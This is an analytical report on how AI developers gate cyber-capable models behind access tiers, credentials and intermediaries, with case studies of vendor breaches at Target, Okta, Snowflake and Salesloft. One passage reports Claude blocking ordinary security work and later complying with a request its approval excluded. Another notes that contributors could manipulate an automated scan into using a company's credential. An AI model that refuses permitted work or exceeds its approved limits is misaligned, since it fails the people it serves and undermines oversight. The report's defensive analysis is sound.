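The most useful figure for developers deciding where to set the boundaries between tiers would be the share of permitted requests that the safeguards block in each tier. Anthropic acknowledges on its help page that such mistakes happen in all its tiers, but it gives no rate. OpenAI's completion rates cover only advanced requests. OpenAI presumably wants the default model to refuse most of those, so a low rate for that model doesn't prove that its safeguards are making mistakes.

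Safeguards can also fail by allowing too much. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes Claude blocking ordinary work in April and then, after Anthropic approved the account, complying with a request that the approval had expressly excluded. This is one practitioner's experience with Opus 4.7 when the program had a single level, and Anthropic has since rebuilt the program. The case still shows that a written limit is only as effective as the filter or refusal that enforces it. If safeguards cannot reliably distinguish two tiers, subdividing them further will add rules but little protection.

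Three or four levels of cyber access therefore seem about right for now. Dividing access further by subject looks more promising than adding levels, because a filter can distinguish a question about viruses from one about passwords far more easily than a security test from an attack.

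## Grants, seats and keys inside a partner organization

If Anthropic approves the hospital-software company for Red Team Access, one of the company's five administrators then has to pass the grant on to the 70 testers.

### From the company to the tester

Companies manage their API use on the Claude Console website, where only administrators and owners can see a grant. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the administrator creates a workspace, adds the approved testers and attaches the grant, which then covers only API traffic from that workspace. If a tester requests the restricted model from another workspace, the API can return a "not found" error, as if the model didn't exist.

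Every company starts with a default workspace, but the administrator cannot attach this grant to it. The likely reason is that the default workspace, according to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, has no member list of its own. Each person's role in the company determines their access to it, so a grant there could reach every programmer who is allowed to use the API.

The new workspace stays inactive until it meets the tier's requirements. The Console marks each unmet requirement and shows the administrator how to meet it.

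Members of a workspace can also have different permissions. A "Workspace User" can only try prompts on a web page, while a "Workspace Developer" can also create API keys. If 30 of the 70 testers never write automated tools, the company could make them Workspace Users, so that 30 fewer people might leak a key.

Claude Enterprise, the version of Anthropic's apps for large companies, uses roles instead of workspaces. An administrator attaches the grant to a custom role and gives that role to a group of staff. The built-in roles don't carry grants, so a tester whose account still has the ordinary "User" role doesn't get the grant, even in the right group. Anthropic says changes to a role can take up to 15 minutes to take effect, so members may keep access for that long after an administrator removes the grant.

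A user with several roles has all the permissions those roles grant, and no role can remove a permission that another role grants. For example, if the company puts its trainees in a group with a "Restricted" role and someone later adds a trainee to the testers' group, that trainee gets the testers' grant despite the "Restricted" role. Anyone who can manage identity and access settings can also edit their own role, so Anthropic advises companies to reserve that permission for trusted staff.

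A small company on Anthropic's Team plan has less control over who gets access. It can get only Defense Access, the lowest tier, which turns on automatically for every user. If six people at a 40-person startup do security work, the other 34 get looser safeguards too. This fits poorly with the principle of least privilege, although Defense Access does not allow exploit development.

### Seventy-five seats

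Red Team Access allows up to 75 approved users and Specialized Access up to 25, while Anthropic sets no default limit for Defense Access. In the two higher tiers, administrators can add only members of the team the company named in its application.

Every administrator of the organization also takes up a seat, because the Console automatically makes them an administrator of every workspace. According to Anthropic's *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console*, nobody can remove them from a workspace while they have that position. The cap counts everyone who could use the model, including those who don't plan to, so the hospital company's five administrators take up seats even though they manage accounts and may never ask the model for an exploit. The company also cannot use the Console to let administrators hand out access while keeping them out of the testers' workspace.

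The 70 testers and 5 administrators fill all 75 seats. If the company also had Specialized Access, the same five administrators would leave room for only 20 testers there. Cutting the administrators from five to two would free three seats and reduce the number of people who can change access. With only one administrator, nobody could change access while that person was ill, so two or three is probably a sensible minimum.

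Now suppose the company appoints a sixth administrator to cover for a colleague on leave. The count rises to 76 and every workspace loses its program access, so all 70 testers have to stop until the company is back within the limit.

The company can fix this by making the newcomer an ordinary user again. A demoted administrator loses access to every workspace except those where someone added them individually. Promoting an existing tester would presumably have avoided the problem, since that person already had a seat, but it would also have let a tester grant access to others.

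### Is failing closed worth the disruption?

A system fails closed if it stops working when something goes wrong, and fails open if it carries on. The Coder Cafe's *Fail Open vs. Fail Closed* describes this as a choice between control and availability. *Reliability, Security, and AI Risk* gives the example of an electronic lock that opens during a power cut so that people can leave the building. A burglar could then get in by cutting the power, so a door meant to keep out intruders may need a lock that stays shut.

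In June 2025, a faulty update to Google Cloud's usage quotas crashed the software that checks requests, causing problems for services including Gmail, Drive and Spotify, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. In its incident report, reproduced on Ventrata's status page, Google promised to make the software fail open, so that it could still serve requests when a check malfunctioned. This makes sense for quotas, because Google loses little if some customers exceed their allowance for an hour. But if the checks on a gated preview failed open, unvetted people could use a model that writes exploits.

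The Console could still fail closed and keep the number of users at 75 without suspending everyone when a 76th is added. It could withhold the grant from the newcomer, or block the appointment until someone frees a seat. Anthropic may have chosen the harsher rule because administrators join every workspace automatically, which makes it awkward to exclude only one. A partner will also notice a complete stoppage at once, whereas it could ignore a warning for months.

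If the hospital company takes two hours to find the cause, 70 testers lose a total of 140 hours of work. The loss could also come during a break-in, when security staff most need the model and a company might well appoint an extra administrator. It is unclear whether analysts with Defense Access would keep their access, because Anthropic writes in one place that "every workspace" loses access and in another that "assigned workspaces" do.

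A strict cap seems worthwhile for tiers this permissive, but suspending everyone is harsher than necessary to enforce it. Partners can avoid most suspensions by leaving two or three seats empty and checking the seat count before they appoint an administrator.

### API keys and their owners

The testers' automated tools also need credentials, such as API keys. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes three kinds of key, which differ in whose permissions they use and in what, besides expiry or deletion, makes them stop working.

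| Type of key | Whose permissions it uses | What else stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | The user who created it | The user leaves the company or loses access to the key's workspace |
| Service account | A named identity for a program | An administrator retires that identity or removes it from the key's workspace |
| Workspace (older type) | None; it belongs to the workspace | An administrator disables the key or closes the workspace |

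A workspace key keeps working after the tester who created it leaves, so a tester who joins a competitor can still use any copy they kept. A personal key stops working when the company removes the tester's account. But this makes a personal key a bad choice for a tool that the whole team shares, because the tool would break when its author left.

Whoever creates a key chooses its lifetime. The Console offers presets from 3 hours to 30 days, a custom period, or no expiry, unless the company has set a maximum. Nobody can extend a key's lifetime later or reactivate an expired key.

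Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* advises customers to replace keys regularly, for example every 90 days. The seven-day limit in Defense Access is much stricter, and workspaces in the two higher tiers must have API keys turned off. Applicants for those tiers also attest to a seven-day replacement rule, which presumably applies to keys they use elsewhere.

Once the stricter Defense Access rules take effect on December 15, automated tools in all three tiers will need another way to authenticate.

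### How a machine proves its identity

The method that Anthropic recommends is workload identity federation. A workload is a program that runs without a person at the keyboard, and federation here means that Anthropic accepts another system's word for which program is calling. Suppose the hospital company rents a cloud server that looks for flaws in its medicine-ordering program every night. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes an exchange that would work like this:

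1. The cloud provider gives the scanning program a digitally signed statement of its identity.
2. The program sends the statement to Anthropic, which checks the signature and compares the details with a rule that the company's administrator wrote.
3. If everything matches, Anthropic returns a short-lived token. The token lets the program act as one service account in one workspace.
4. Shortly before the token expires, the program repeats the exchange and gets a new one.

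With workload identity federation, no tester has to copy a secret key into a file. People working at a keyboard don't need a key either, because they can sign in interactively. Anthropic made federation generally available in June, and its audit logs record every exchange and request under the service account's name, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026).

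A token lasts an hour by default, and the administrator can choose any lifetime from one minute to 24 hours. The cloud provider's statement also expires, and this puts a second limit on the token. If *L* is the lifetime in the administrator's rule and *R* is the time left on the statement, then

token lifetime = the smaller of *L* and 2*R*, but at least 60 seconds

If the rule allows one hour and the statement has 10 minutes left, the token lasts 20 minutes. Without this limit, a program could keep its access to the model long after the cloud provider had stopped vouching for it.

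Federation can still give the wrong people access. If the administrator's rule accepts every program on the company's cloud account instead of just the nightly scanner, any programmer with a server there can run a program that uses the testers' permissions. If a permanent cloud password can produce new identity statements, the company has only replaced one permanent secret with another, which a thief might also steal.

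An old key can also stay in use by accident. Anthropic's software for programmers looks for an API key before it tries federation, so if a key is left in the scanner's settings, the scanner keeps using it without any warning. The company may believe it has switched to federation when it hasn't. In a workspace that bans keys, the leftover key should fail, so someone would at least learn that it is there.

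The December 15 deadline will probably be hardest on independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software. They have to set up federation by then, because any tool that still depends on a key will lose its program access that day. They don't need their own identity system, since federation accepts statements from services such as GitHub Actions, which many of them already use to test their code.

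### How long a leaked credential stays useful

Suppose a credential lasts for a time *T* and leaks at a random moment during its life. It is equally likely to leak early or late, so on average half its life remains:

average exposure = *T* / 2

| Credential | Lifetime | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Token with default settings | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Token with the longest setting | 24 hours | 12 hours |
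| Key under the Defense Access rule | 7 days | 3.5 days |
| Key replaced on a 90-day schedule | 90 days | 45 days |
| Permanent key | No limit | No limit |

The default token cuts average exposure by a factor of 168 compared with the seven-day key. The harm a thief can do in that time also depends on how fast the model answers. If the hospital company limited its workspace to 50 requests a minute, a thief could send at most 1,500 requests in 30 minutes and 252,000 in 3.5 days. Administrators can set a limit for each workspace, and a low limit is worth setting because even 1,500 answers from a model that writes exploits could do serious harm.

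Real leaks are less evenly spread than the formula assumes. Programmers often leak keys in code they publish, and if they publish a seven-day key on the day they create it, it is exposed for nearly the full week. A thief who controls the server can keep requesting new tokens until someone cuts off his access, so a short lifetime helps little.

Expiry matters most when nobody notices the leak. If the company always discovers a leak and cancels the key after *D* days, and *D* is no longer than *T*, the average exposure is

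*D* − *D*² / (2*T*)

If the company discovers the exposure after two days, a seven-day key is exposed for about 1.7 days on average and a permanent key for 2 days, a small difference. If discovery takes two months, the averages are 3.5 days and about 60 days.

Slow discovery of leaked credentials seems to be common. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that more than 64% of the credentials the company had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. It also counts about 1.28 million leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has a commercial reason to publicize the problem, but even a much smaller number would include plenty of keys that nobody has cancelled.

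Automatic scanning catches some leaks quickly. GitHub searches public projects for Claude keys and notifies Anthropic, which deactivates them and emails their owners. The scan doesn't catch a key that a tester posts in a private chat. GitGuardian found that about 28% of incidents began entirely outside code repositories, in workplace tools such as Slack and Jira.

### The xAI keys

A single key can expose a lot, as two leaks involving xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed in 2025. In each case, someone accidentally published a private API key on GitHub.

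The first key belonged to a member of xAI's technical staff. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that it gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. Some were unreleased versions of the Grok chatbot, and others appeared to have been trained on data from Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian alerted the employee on March 2. The key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

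In July, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government cost-cutting body, published a script containing another xAI key. The key gave access to at least 52 models, including one created four days earlier. The employee took the script down after a warning from a security researcher, but the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its story. Anyone who had copied the key could keep using it until xAI revoked it.

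KrebsOnSecurity did not report any misuse of either key, and neither leak came from a partner in a program like Anthropic's. But the failures would be just as serious in a gated preview. With a seven-day limit, the first key would have expired by March 9 at the latest, if it already existed when GitGuardian sent its warning. The limit would have helped less with the second leak, which became public within about a day.

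Narrower permissions would have helped in both cases. The first key authenticated as its owner and gave access to everything the owner could use. Few people need 60 models for one piece of work, and a key limited to one project might have exposed two or three. The first warning also went only to the employee who had made the mistake. A company that wants a quick response needs to send such warnings to its security team as well, or have a system that cancels the key automatically.

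### What the software enforces and what the partner promises

The Console enforces some of Anthropic's requirements, but the hospital company meets others only if its staff do what the company promised in its application.

| Requirement for Red Team Access | What Anthropic relies on |
|---|---|
| Only assigned workspaces can use the grant | The Console |
| No more than 75 seats | The Console |
| API keys turned off in the workspace | The Console |
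| Every tester added belongs to the named team | The company's word |
| Testers use devices that the company controls | The company's word |
| The company restricts outbound network connections | The company's word |
| Testers have passed background checks | The company's word |

The Console can count 75 people, but it cannot verify that each of them works on the red team. Anthropic can only partly verify how testers sign in. When they sign in through their employer's login system, Anthropic generally has to trust that the system required a security key.

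A promise made honestly in October can become false by January. Suppose the hospital company checks the backgrounds of all 70 testers before it applies. One of them resigns in the new year, and a manager adds a replacement before the replacement's background check is finished. The seat count stays at 75, the workspace stays active, and Anthropic will probably learn about the unfinished check only if something goes wrong. An enforced rule doesn't weaken in this way, because the software applies it equally to every tester, including replacements.

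Partners can use settings to enforce some of their own promises. If an administrator at the hospital company sets a seven-day maximum lifetime for new keys, the company doesn't have to rely on 70 people remembering to choose it. Another developer, Mistral AI, describes a similar control in *API key expiration policy*. Mistral's servers apply the limit however a customer creates the key, and if someone requests a longer lifetime, the key gets the latest expiration date the policy allows. The hospital company could also use Anthropic's list of approved internet addresses, so that a stolen key fails when used from an outside network.

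Background checks are harder to automate, but the company could have its personnel system add people to the testers' group only after their checks come back, so that a manager in a hurry couldn't give them access early.

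## Access through cloud platforms, products and service firms

The hospital-software company has so far dealt directly with Anthropic. Many companies instead use a model through a cloud provider, a programming tool or a security firm. The developer then knows less about who is using the model and why. The intermediary also has permissions that its customers lack, so it can become a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare.

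Suppose a security vendor builds a restricted model into a product with 2,000 customers. The developer has vetted only the vendor, but people at all 2,000 customer companies can affect what the product uses the model to do. The developer can reduce the risk by limiting what those people can send to the model and how much of its output they see.

### Linking a cloud account

A company that rents servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can use Claude through the same account and pay for it on the same bill. The developer still decides who gets a restricted model. For example, Microsoft told customers of Foundry, its service for running AI models, that Anthropic alone decided who could access Mythos Preview.

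To get looser safeguards on a cloud account, a company must prove to Anthropic that it controls the account. Its administrator enters the account's details in Anthropic's verification portal, then completes a setup step inside the cloud account. A company can link up to ten Amazon accounts or Google projects, and adding one later doesn't require a new application. After approval, the administrator turns on the tier for the linked accounts. Access to Mythos models starts about five business days later.

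Anthropic advises companies with several tiers to keep each grant in its own workspace, role or cloud account. The hospital company could give its testers a cloud account separate from the one that runs its products. Anthropic describes its seat counter as part of the Console, so a company using a cloud account may have to count its own users.

### Who can read the prompts

The cloud routes differ in who can examine a tester's prompts afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic handles the stored data from Claude Platform on AWS, a version of its own service sold through Amazon's cloud division. But data from Amazon Bedrock, which offers many developers' models, stays with AWS. In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic runs the model and processes the data, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. On Google's Agent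 Platform, companies in the verification program must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

In June, AWS required Bedrock customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 to let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. AWS's *Data retention* now calls the sharing setting a legacy option and says AWS doesn't share this content with developers. Instead, AWS stores Fable traffic for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review what automated filters flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

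This arrangement doesn't yet satisfy the Cyber Verification Program, which requires human review of safety flags by default. In October, Anthropic wrote that Bedrock didn't support that review. AWS's documentation describes human review for Fable, so Anthropic may want a different kind for approved security teams, or one company's page may be out of date. For now, the program is open on Bedrock only to organizations with an exemption from data retention. The only Bedrock customers who can get looser safeguards are therefore those with the least monitoring, though Anthropic presumably has other reasons to trust them.

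Anthropic says some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. If AWS keeps the records of Bedrock traffic, Anthropic cannot include that traffic when it looks for such misuse, though an AWS reviewer may recognize a single suspicious prompt as easily as an Anthropic reviewer would.

### OpenAI's limits on other companies' platforms

In April, OpenAI warned of limits on other companies' platforms, explaining that it could have "less direct visibility into the user, the environment, or the purpose" of a request there.

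Four months later it offered both Daybreak tiers through Bedrock, as OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced. Customers who want GPT-5.6-Cyber on Bedrock have to enroll with OpenAI before requesting access through their AWS account team. Amazon says nobody can access customers' prompts or outputs for either model, and that neither requires sharing data with OpenAI. AWS keeps flagged traffic from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days for automated checks, though eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing.

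OpenAI therefore seems to have accepted much of the loss of visibility it warned about, and on this route it depends heavily on vetting customers beforehand. The models on Bedrock are also older. At the end of November, OpenAI listed two Daybreak models for Bedrock, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, but not GPT-6 Cyber. The reason could be caution or just the usual delay in bringing a model to another company's servers.

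OpenAI also bars customers from reselling Daybreak access, building it into a product for outsiders, or passing outsiders' requests through it. In June, OpenAI wanted customers to reserve a whole organization or workspace for internal security work. It now lets them turn on Daybreak for internal projects and leave it off for projects that serve their own customers. This is more convenient, but an administrator who turns it on for the wrong project could give the public access with looser safeguards.

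### Coding tools

Many programmers use Claude inside another company's software, such as the code editor Cursor. Anthropic offers only Defense Access and Red Team Access through such platforms.

Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* describes how customers could get looser safeguards for three Opus models in August. An administrator put the security team in a group and applied to Anthropic from Cursor's dashboard. Any agreement was between the customer and Anthropic, and Cursor took on none of Anthropic's obligations. After approval, the administrator could turn on the looser safeguards for that group only. Cursor had to suspend its usual privacy promise for those requests because Anthropic didn't allow zero data retention.

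Cursor checked each customer's approval status every two hours, so its dashboard could be up to two hours out of date. The delay probably matters little for security, because Anthropic's API does the blocking and Anthropic could presumably restore blocks without waiting for Cursor.

A platform can also leave honest users with nowhere to apply. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a developer of security apps complained that most of their prompts were being refused. Anthropic had told them to apply through Cursor, which had no application process yet.

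### Security work for clients

By default, approval from Anthropic covers work on an organization's own code, products and systems. It also covers bug bounty research that someone does independently. Work for customers counts as external use and needs a further approval for each service or product. Anthropic divides these offerings into three types:

| Offering | What the customer gets | Status |
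|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed; the customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | A defensive tool; the customer cannot direct the model or see its raw output | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention on |
| Unconstrained product | Anything else, such as a tool that lets customers prompt the model | Not yet available |

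The hospital company's outside testing firm therefore needs approval for its own tier and then for its managed service. It must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. It must also name a security contact and the company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide within about a week. A firm that serves customers without this approval can lose its place in the program.

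In a managed service, clients reach the model through a trained employee, who can ask for proof that a client owns a server before testing it. A filter cannot easily do this. But staff are expensive, and a firm whose staff review every result can serve only a limited number of clients. A constrained product can serve far more, but its designers have to anticipate misuse that an employee might have noticed.

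OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, where partners can either build its models into products with limited workflows and selected outputs or offer managed services in which their trained staff operate the model. The program began in June with GPT-5.5, and ITPro reported that direct access to the model would stay with the partners. Since an expansion in August, approved partners have been able to use Daybreak Blue or Red, depending on the work, according to the announcement reprinted by Pipeline.

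### Claude Security

Anthropic's own example of giving customers a result without the model is Claude Security, which looks for flaws in a company's code. It is in beta for Claude Enterprise customers, and since August its scans have run on a Mythos model. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* describes the process:

1. The company connects up to eight code repositories to a project.
2. Claude reads the code and writes a threat model, which covers matters such as how the company runs the software and who can reach it.
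3. Claude scans the code and reviews its own findings before showing them to anyone.
4. The user gets a list of flaws, each with a severity rating, its location in the code, an explanation of how an attack would work, and advice on fixing it.
5. When programmers change the code, Claude scans it again and checks whether they have fixed the earlier flaws.

The user never prompts the Mythos model that does the scanning. Each project has a chat window, but it uses a different model, which the team chooses from those the company allows. Clicking "Fix" opens Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with the models the company can already use. Anthropic said in August that the scan "does not extend Mythos access to other surfaces".

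Suppose a programmer at the hospital company has no grant, and a scan finds that an outsider could change medicine orders. She can read the scan's explanation and ask Claude Code for a patch, which a person must approve before anyone applies it. If she asks the chat for a working exploit, the request goes to an ordinary model, presumably with its usual safeguards.

### Does hiding the model lower the risk?

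Anthropic offers the model's results without direct access to the model because it considers direct access much riskier than receiving only a patch or a security alert. A user with direct access can steer the model toward harm. Anthropic and its partners also have measures to check that the model stays within its task.

The argument is convincing as far as steering goes. Someone who steals a tester's account can choose a target, ask for an exploit, and rephrase the request after a refusal. A stolen Claude Security account gives the thief a tool that looks for flaws in connected code and reports them in a fixed format, but won't write an attack or run it against a target.

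But a Claude Security finding contains more than a patch or an alert. It includes an explanation of how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw, which is a large part of what an attacker needs to know. Anthropic's terms allow customers to scan only code that they own and have the rights to scan, and they exclude open-source projects outside the customer's own codebase. A customer who broke that rule would be using Mythos to find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for a product that returns only patches than for Claude Security.

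Users also have some influence over the scan, since they can edit the threat model and add documents about their systems. Removing this influence completely would make scans less accurate.

Anthropic hasn't published a measurement of how much the risk falls. A useful test would give one group of professional testers direct access to Mythos and another group only the product, set both the same harmful tasks on practice systems, and count how many each group completed.

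### A list of flaws is itself sensitive

Someone who steals the hospital company's findings doesn't need the model, because Mythos has already done the searching. How much they get depends on how quickly the company repairs its code. If the company finds flaws at a steady rate,

open flaws = new flaws per month × average months to repair one

If, hypothetically, the list gains 20 new flaws a month and each takes an average of 1.5 months to repair, it contains about 30 open flaws at any time. Cutting the average repair time to half a month reduces that number to about 10. Faster repairs therefore leave fewer open flaws for a thief who gets past every access check. A stolen list covers only one company's code, but a flaw in a medicine-ordering program could affect every hospital that uses it.

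Claude Security has its own permissions for findings. The "View" role only lets a person read them, "Triage" also lets them update a finding's status and start fixes, and "Full" adds control over settings and sharing. These permissions don't always match those for the code. For example, if a project's owner leaves the company, the project passes to someone else, who can then see its findings even for repositories they cannot open on GitHub. Companies can also send notices of new findings to services such as Slack and Jira, where many more people may see them.

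Project Glasswing's original confidentiality rules reflected a concern that attackers could target partners, Quartz (2026) reported. But secrecy also means that other organizations with the same flaws are not warned. In May, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". Anthropic said the same day that it would let Mythos users share information about threats with others who might have similar flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026).

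### When the company in between makes a mistake

Even careful companies can give customers conflicting instructions. In November, a setup guide in AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* told users to generate a long-term API key, although members of Anthropic's verification program promise to replace their keys at least every seven days. The guide also still required a data-sharing setting that AWS elsewhere called legacy. A customer who followed the guide could easily break the program's key-replacement rule, though this isn't evidence of a break-in.

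Automated tools can let people use permissions they were not given. Anthropic offers a separate Claude Security plugin that runs on whatever models the customer can already use. A company can set it to scan every change that programmers propose to a project on GitHub. Anthropic warns customers to do this only where they trust everyone who can add code, because a contributor could manipulate the scan into sending requests with the company's credential. In a public project, the scan's report could also reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

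If the hospital company used a credential from the testers' workspace for this job, any programmer who could change the code might be able to use the testers' permissions. Anthropic recommends creating a credential for the job alone, which the company could do in a workspace without a grant. The company can correct its own settings this way, but it cannot inspect the settings of a vendor that runs Mythos for 2,000 customers, and one mistake in that vendor's settings could expose many customers at once.

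## Contractor and vendor breaches in ordinary companies

Ordinary companies have given suppliers access to their systems for decades, and the resulting breaches are much better documented than those in AI programs. Third parties such as suppliers and contractors played a part in 15% of the confirmed data breaches in the 2024 edition of Verizon's yearly study and 30% in the 2025 edition, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). The share reached 48% in the 2026 edition, as Expert Insights reported in *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026).

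Suppliers did not necessarily cause nearly half of all breaches. The 2025 edition highlighted incidents in which thieves reused stolen passwords on a supplier's service, which can happen without a break-in at the supplier. One break-in at a supplier can also lead to breaches at hundreds of its customers, so a few large incidents may account for much of the rise. The latest figure is somewhat dated because Verizon (2026) based it on 2025 data.

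Broken access control is a different kind of failure, in which software doesn't properly check what a user may do. For example, a website might show a customer someone else's invoice. This failure tops the 2025 list of web application risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that studies software security. OWASP found at least one of the category's 40 weaknesses in 3.73% of the applications tested, CPO Magazine reported. One of these weaknesses is failing to deny access by default.

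In the five company breaches below, however, the intruders mostly used valid credentials, so the software let them in.

### Target's refrigeration contractor

In 2013, Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor, had remote access to the network of Target, one of the largest US retailers. Fazio used it for electronic billing, submitting contracts and managing projects. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report based on press coverage and outside analyses, describes how thieves used infected emails to steal Fazio's login details. They entered Target's network on November 12, and by the end of the month they had installed malware on most of Target's cash registers, where it copied card details as customers paid.

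The thieves took the details of about 40 million payment cards from Target, and names, addresses or other contact details for up to 70 million customers. Nobody had publicly established how they got from a contractor's account to the cash registers. A former member of Target's security team thought the company had probably not fully isolated the billing system from the rest of its network.

Target rarely asked minor contractors for a second sign-in factor, according to a former manager. It had still passed an assessment in September against the card industry's security standard. The standard required two factors for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system wasn't technically part of one, so Target could comply and still leave Fazio's account protected only by a password.

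Target's security software detected the malware on November 30 and again on December 2, the day the thieves began sending the data out. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security team had not enabled that feature. The team also did not act on the alerts, which the committee's staff thought it might have mistaken for false alarms. Target learned of the theft from the US Department of Justice on December 12 and removed most of the malware by December 15, 33 days after the thieves got in.

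The committee's staff listed several measures that might have stopped the theft. Target could have required two-factor authentication for its vendors, removed default accounts it didn't need, and let its servers send data only to approved destinations. Fazio could have trained its employees to recognize malicious emails and bought proper security software. Investigators said the company relied on a free program, meant for home users, that didn't scan continuously.

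### Two breaches of Okta's customer support

Okta sells login systems to other companies. Its support staff help customers whose employees cannot sign in, so an intruder with a support engineer's access might be able to reach many companies.

In January 2022, some of Okta's support engineers worked for an outside firm, Sitel. Okta (2022) investigated and concluded that an intruder had controlled one Sitel engineer's workstation for 25 minutes. During that time the intruder opened two customers' accounts in Okta's support tool and saw some information in Slack and Jira, but did not manage to change any settings, reset any passwords or impersonate a customer.

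In a timeline published during the investigation, Okta (2022) described a January 20 alert about an attempt to get into the engineer's Okta account. The attempt failed because the engineer didn't approve the second sign-in factor. Okta's security team began examining the alert at 23:46, and the service desk had suspended the account 42 minutes later.

But Okta didn't manage the engineer's workstation and depended on Sitel to find out what had happened on it. Sitel's forensic firm worked on the case until March 10. Okta began notifying customers only on March 22, a day after it learned that the intruder had taken screenshots. It still couldn't tell which customers the intruder had reached, so it counted as possibly affected every customer whose account any Sitel engineer had opened over five days. There were 366 of these companies, and 364 turned out to be unaffected.

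Okta ended its relationship with Sitel and took over management of all third-party devices that could access its support tools. Both changes made it easier to investigate a break-in. Okta also reduced the information a support engineer can see, which limited what an intruder could take.

None of this prevented the next breach. Bradbury (2023) explains in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that an Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in their laptop's browser. The username and password of a service account for the support system had been saved to that profile. An intruder probably got these credentials by breaking into the employee's personal Google account or a personal device.

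From September 28 to October 17, 2023, an intruder could open files that customers had sent to Okta's support staff, and took files belonging to 134 customers. Some were recordings of browser sessions, which support staff use to work out why a page isn't loading properly. Such a recording can contain a session token, which keeps a user signed in. The intruder used these tokens to take over sessions at five customers. Security keys would not have prevented this, because the users had already signed in to those sessions.

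Three customers reported suspicious activity to Okta before it found the intrusion itself. The password-manager company 1Password did so on September 29, BeyondTrust, which later joined Project Glasswing, on October 2, and a third customer on October 12. Okta at first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. For 14 days its investigators missed the stolen files in the support system's logs, because the system recorded a download differently depending on which page the user had opened the file from, and they were looking for only one kind of entry. On October 13, BeyondTrust gave them an IP address the intruder had used. They used it to identify the compromised service account three days later and disabled the account the next day.

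Okta also underestimated the damage, at first saying that the breach affected less than 1% of its customers. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that Okta admitted in late November that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used its support system. A list of the people who manage their companies' logins is useful for writing convincing phishing messages.

Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, said the company had blocked personal Google profiles on its work laptops and added monitoring to the support system. He said it had also introduced a feature that makes a customer's administrators sign in again if their session moves to a different network, so that a stolen session token is harder to use.

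### Four-year-old passwords at Snowflake's customers

Snowflake stores and analyzes data for other companies. In 2024 a group of thieves signed in to many of its customers' accounts, copied the data and tried to extort money from the owners. Snowflake and Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, told roughly 165 organizations that they might be affected. The victims included Santander and Ticketmaster, according to Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree*.

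The thieves logged in with Snowflake customers' passwords and did not break into Snowflake itself. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* explains that malware had collected the passwords from computers elsewhere, some as early as 2020. Some of the infected computers belonged to contractors. Computer Weekly reported that contractors used personal or unmonitored laptops to work for several clients, often with administrator rights. Malware on one such laptop could collect administrator passwords for several otherwise unconnected companies.

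According to Mandiant, quoted by TechTarget, the stolen passwords still worked because the affected accounts didn't require a second factor, some customers hadn't changed their passwords for as long as four years, and they hadn't restricted sign-ins to trusted locations. Fixing any one of these problems would probably have stopped many of the thefts. Yearly password changes, for example, would have made a password stolen in 2020 useless by 2024.

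The earliest known theft attempts date from April 14. Mandiant started investigating five days later, when it found stolen data from a database it couldn't yet identify, and by May 14 it had determined that data had been stolen from several Snowflake customers. In June, Snowflake was working on a plan to require multi-factor sign-in, CyberScoop reported.

When a second factor is optional, every customer has to decide to turn it on, and some never will. A supplier that requires it makes that decision once for everyone. The principle of fail-safe defaults also favors requiring it. Snowflake left the choice to its customers, and could reasonably point out that they had chosen not to use a second factor.

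### Stolen tokens from a chat tool

Drift, owned by Salesloft, is a chat tool that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Companies can connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Each connection uses OAuth tokens, which let Drift use the company's Salesforce account without a person signing in.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into the company's account on GitHub, where it stores its code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then reached the cloud servers of its Drift product and took customers' access tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that the intruder used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts from August 8 until at least August 18. The tokens also opened a very small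 number of Google email accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on August 20, but the intrusion had started by March 22. Salesloft had about four and a half months to discover the intruder before the first known thefts from its customers. Short-lived tokens alone would not have prevented those thefts, because the intruder also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to get a new token when the old one expires.

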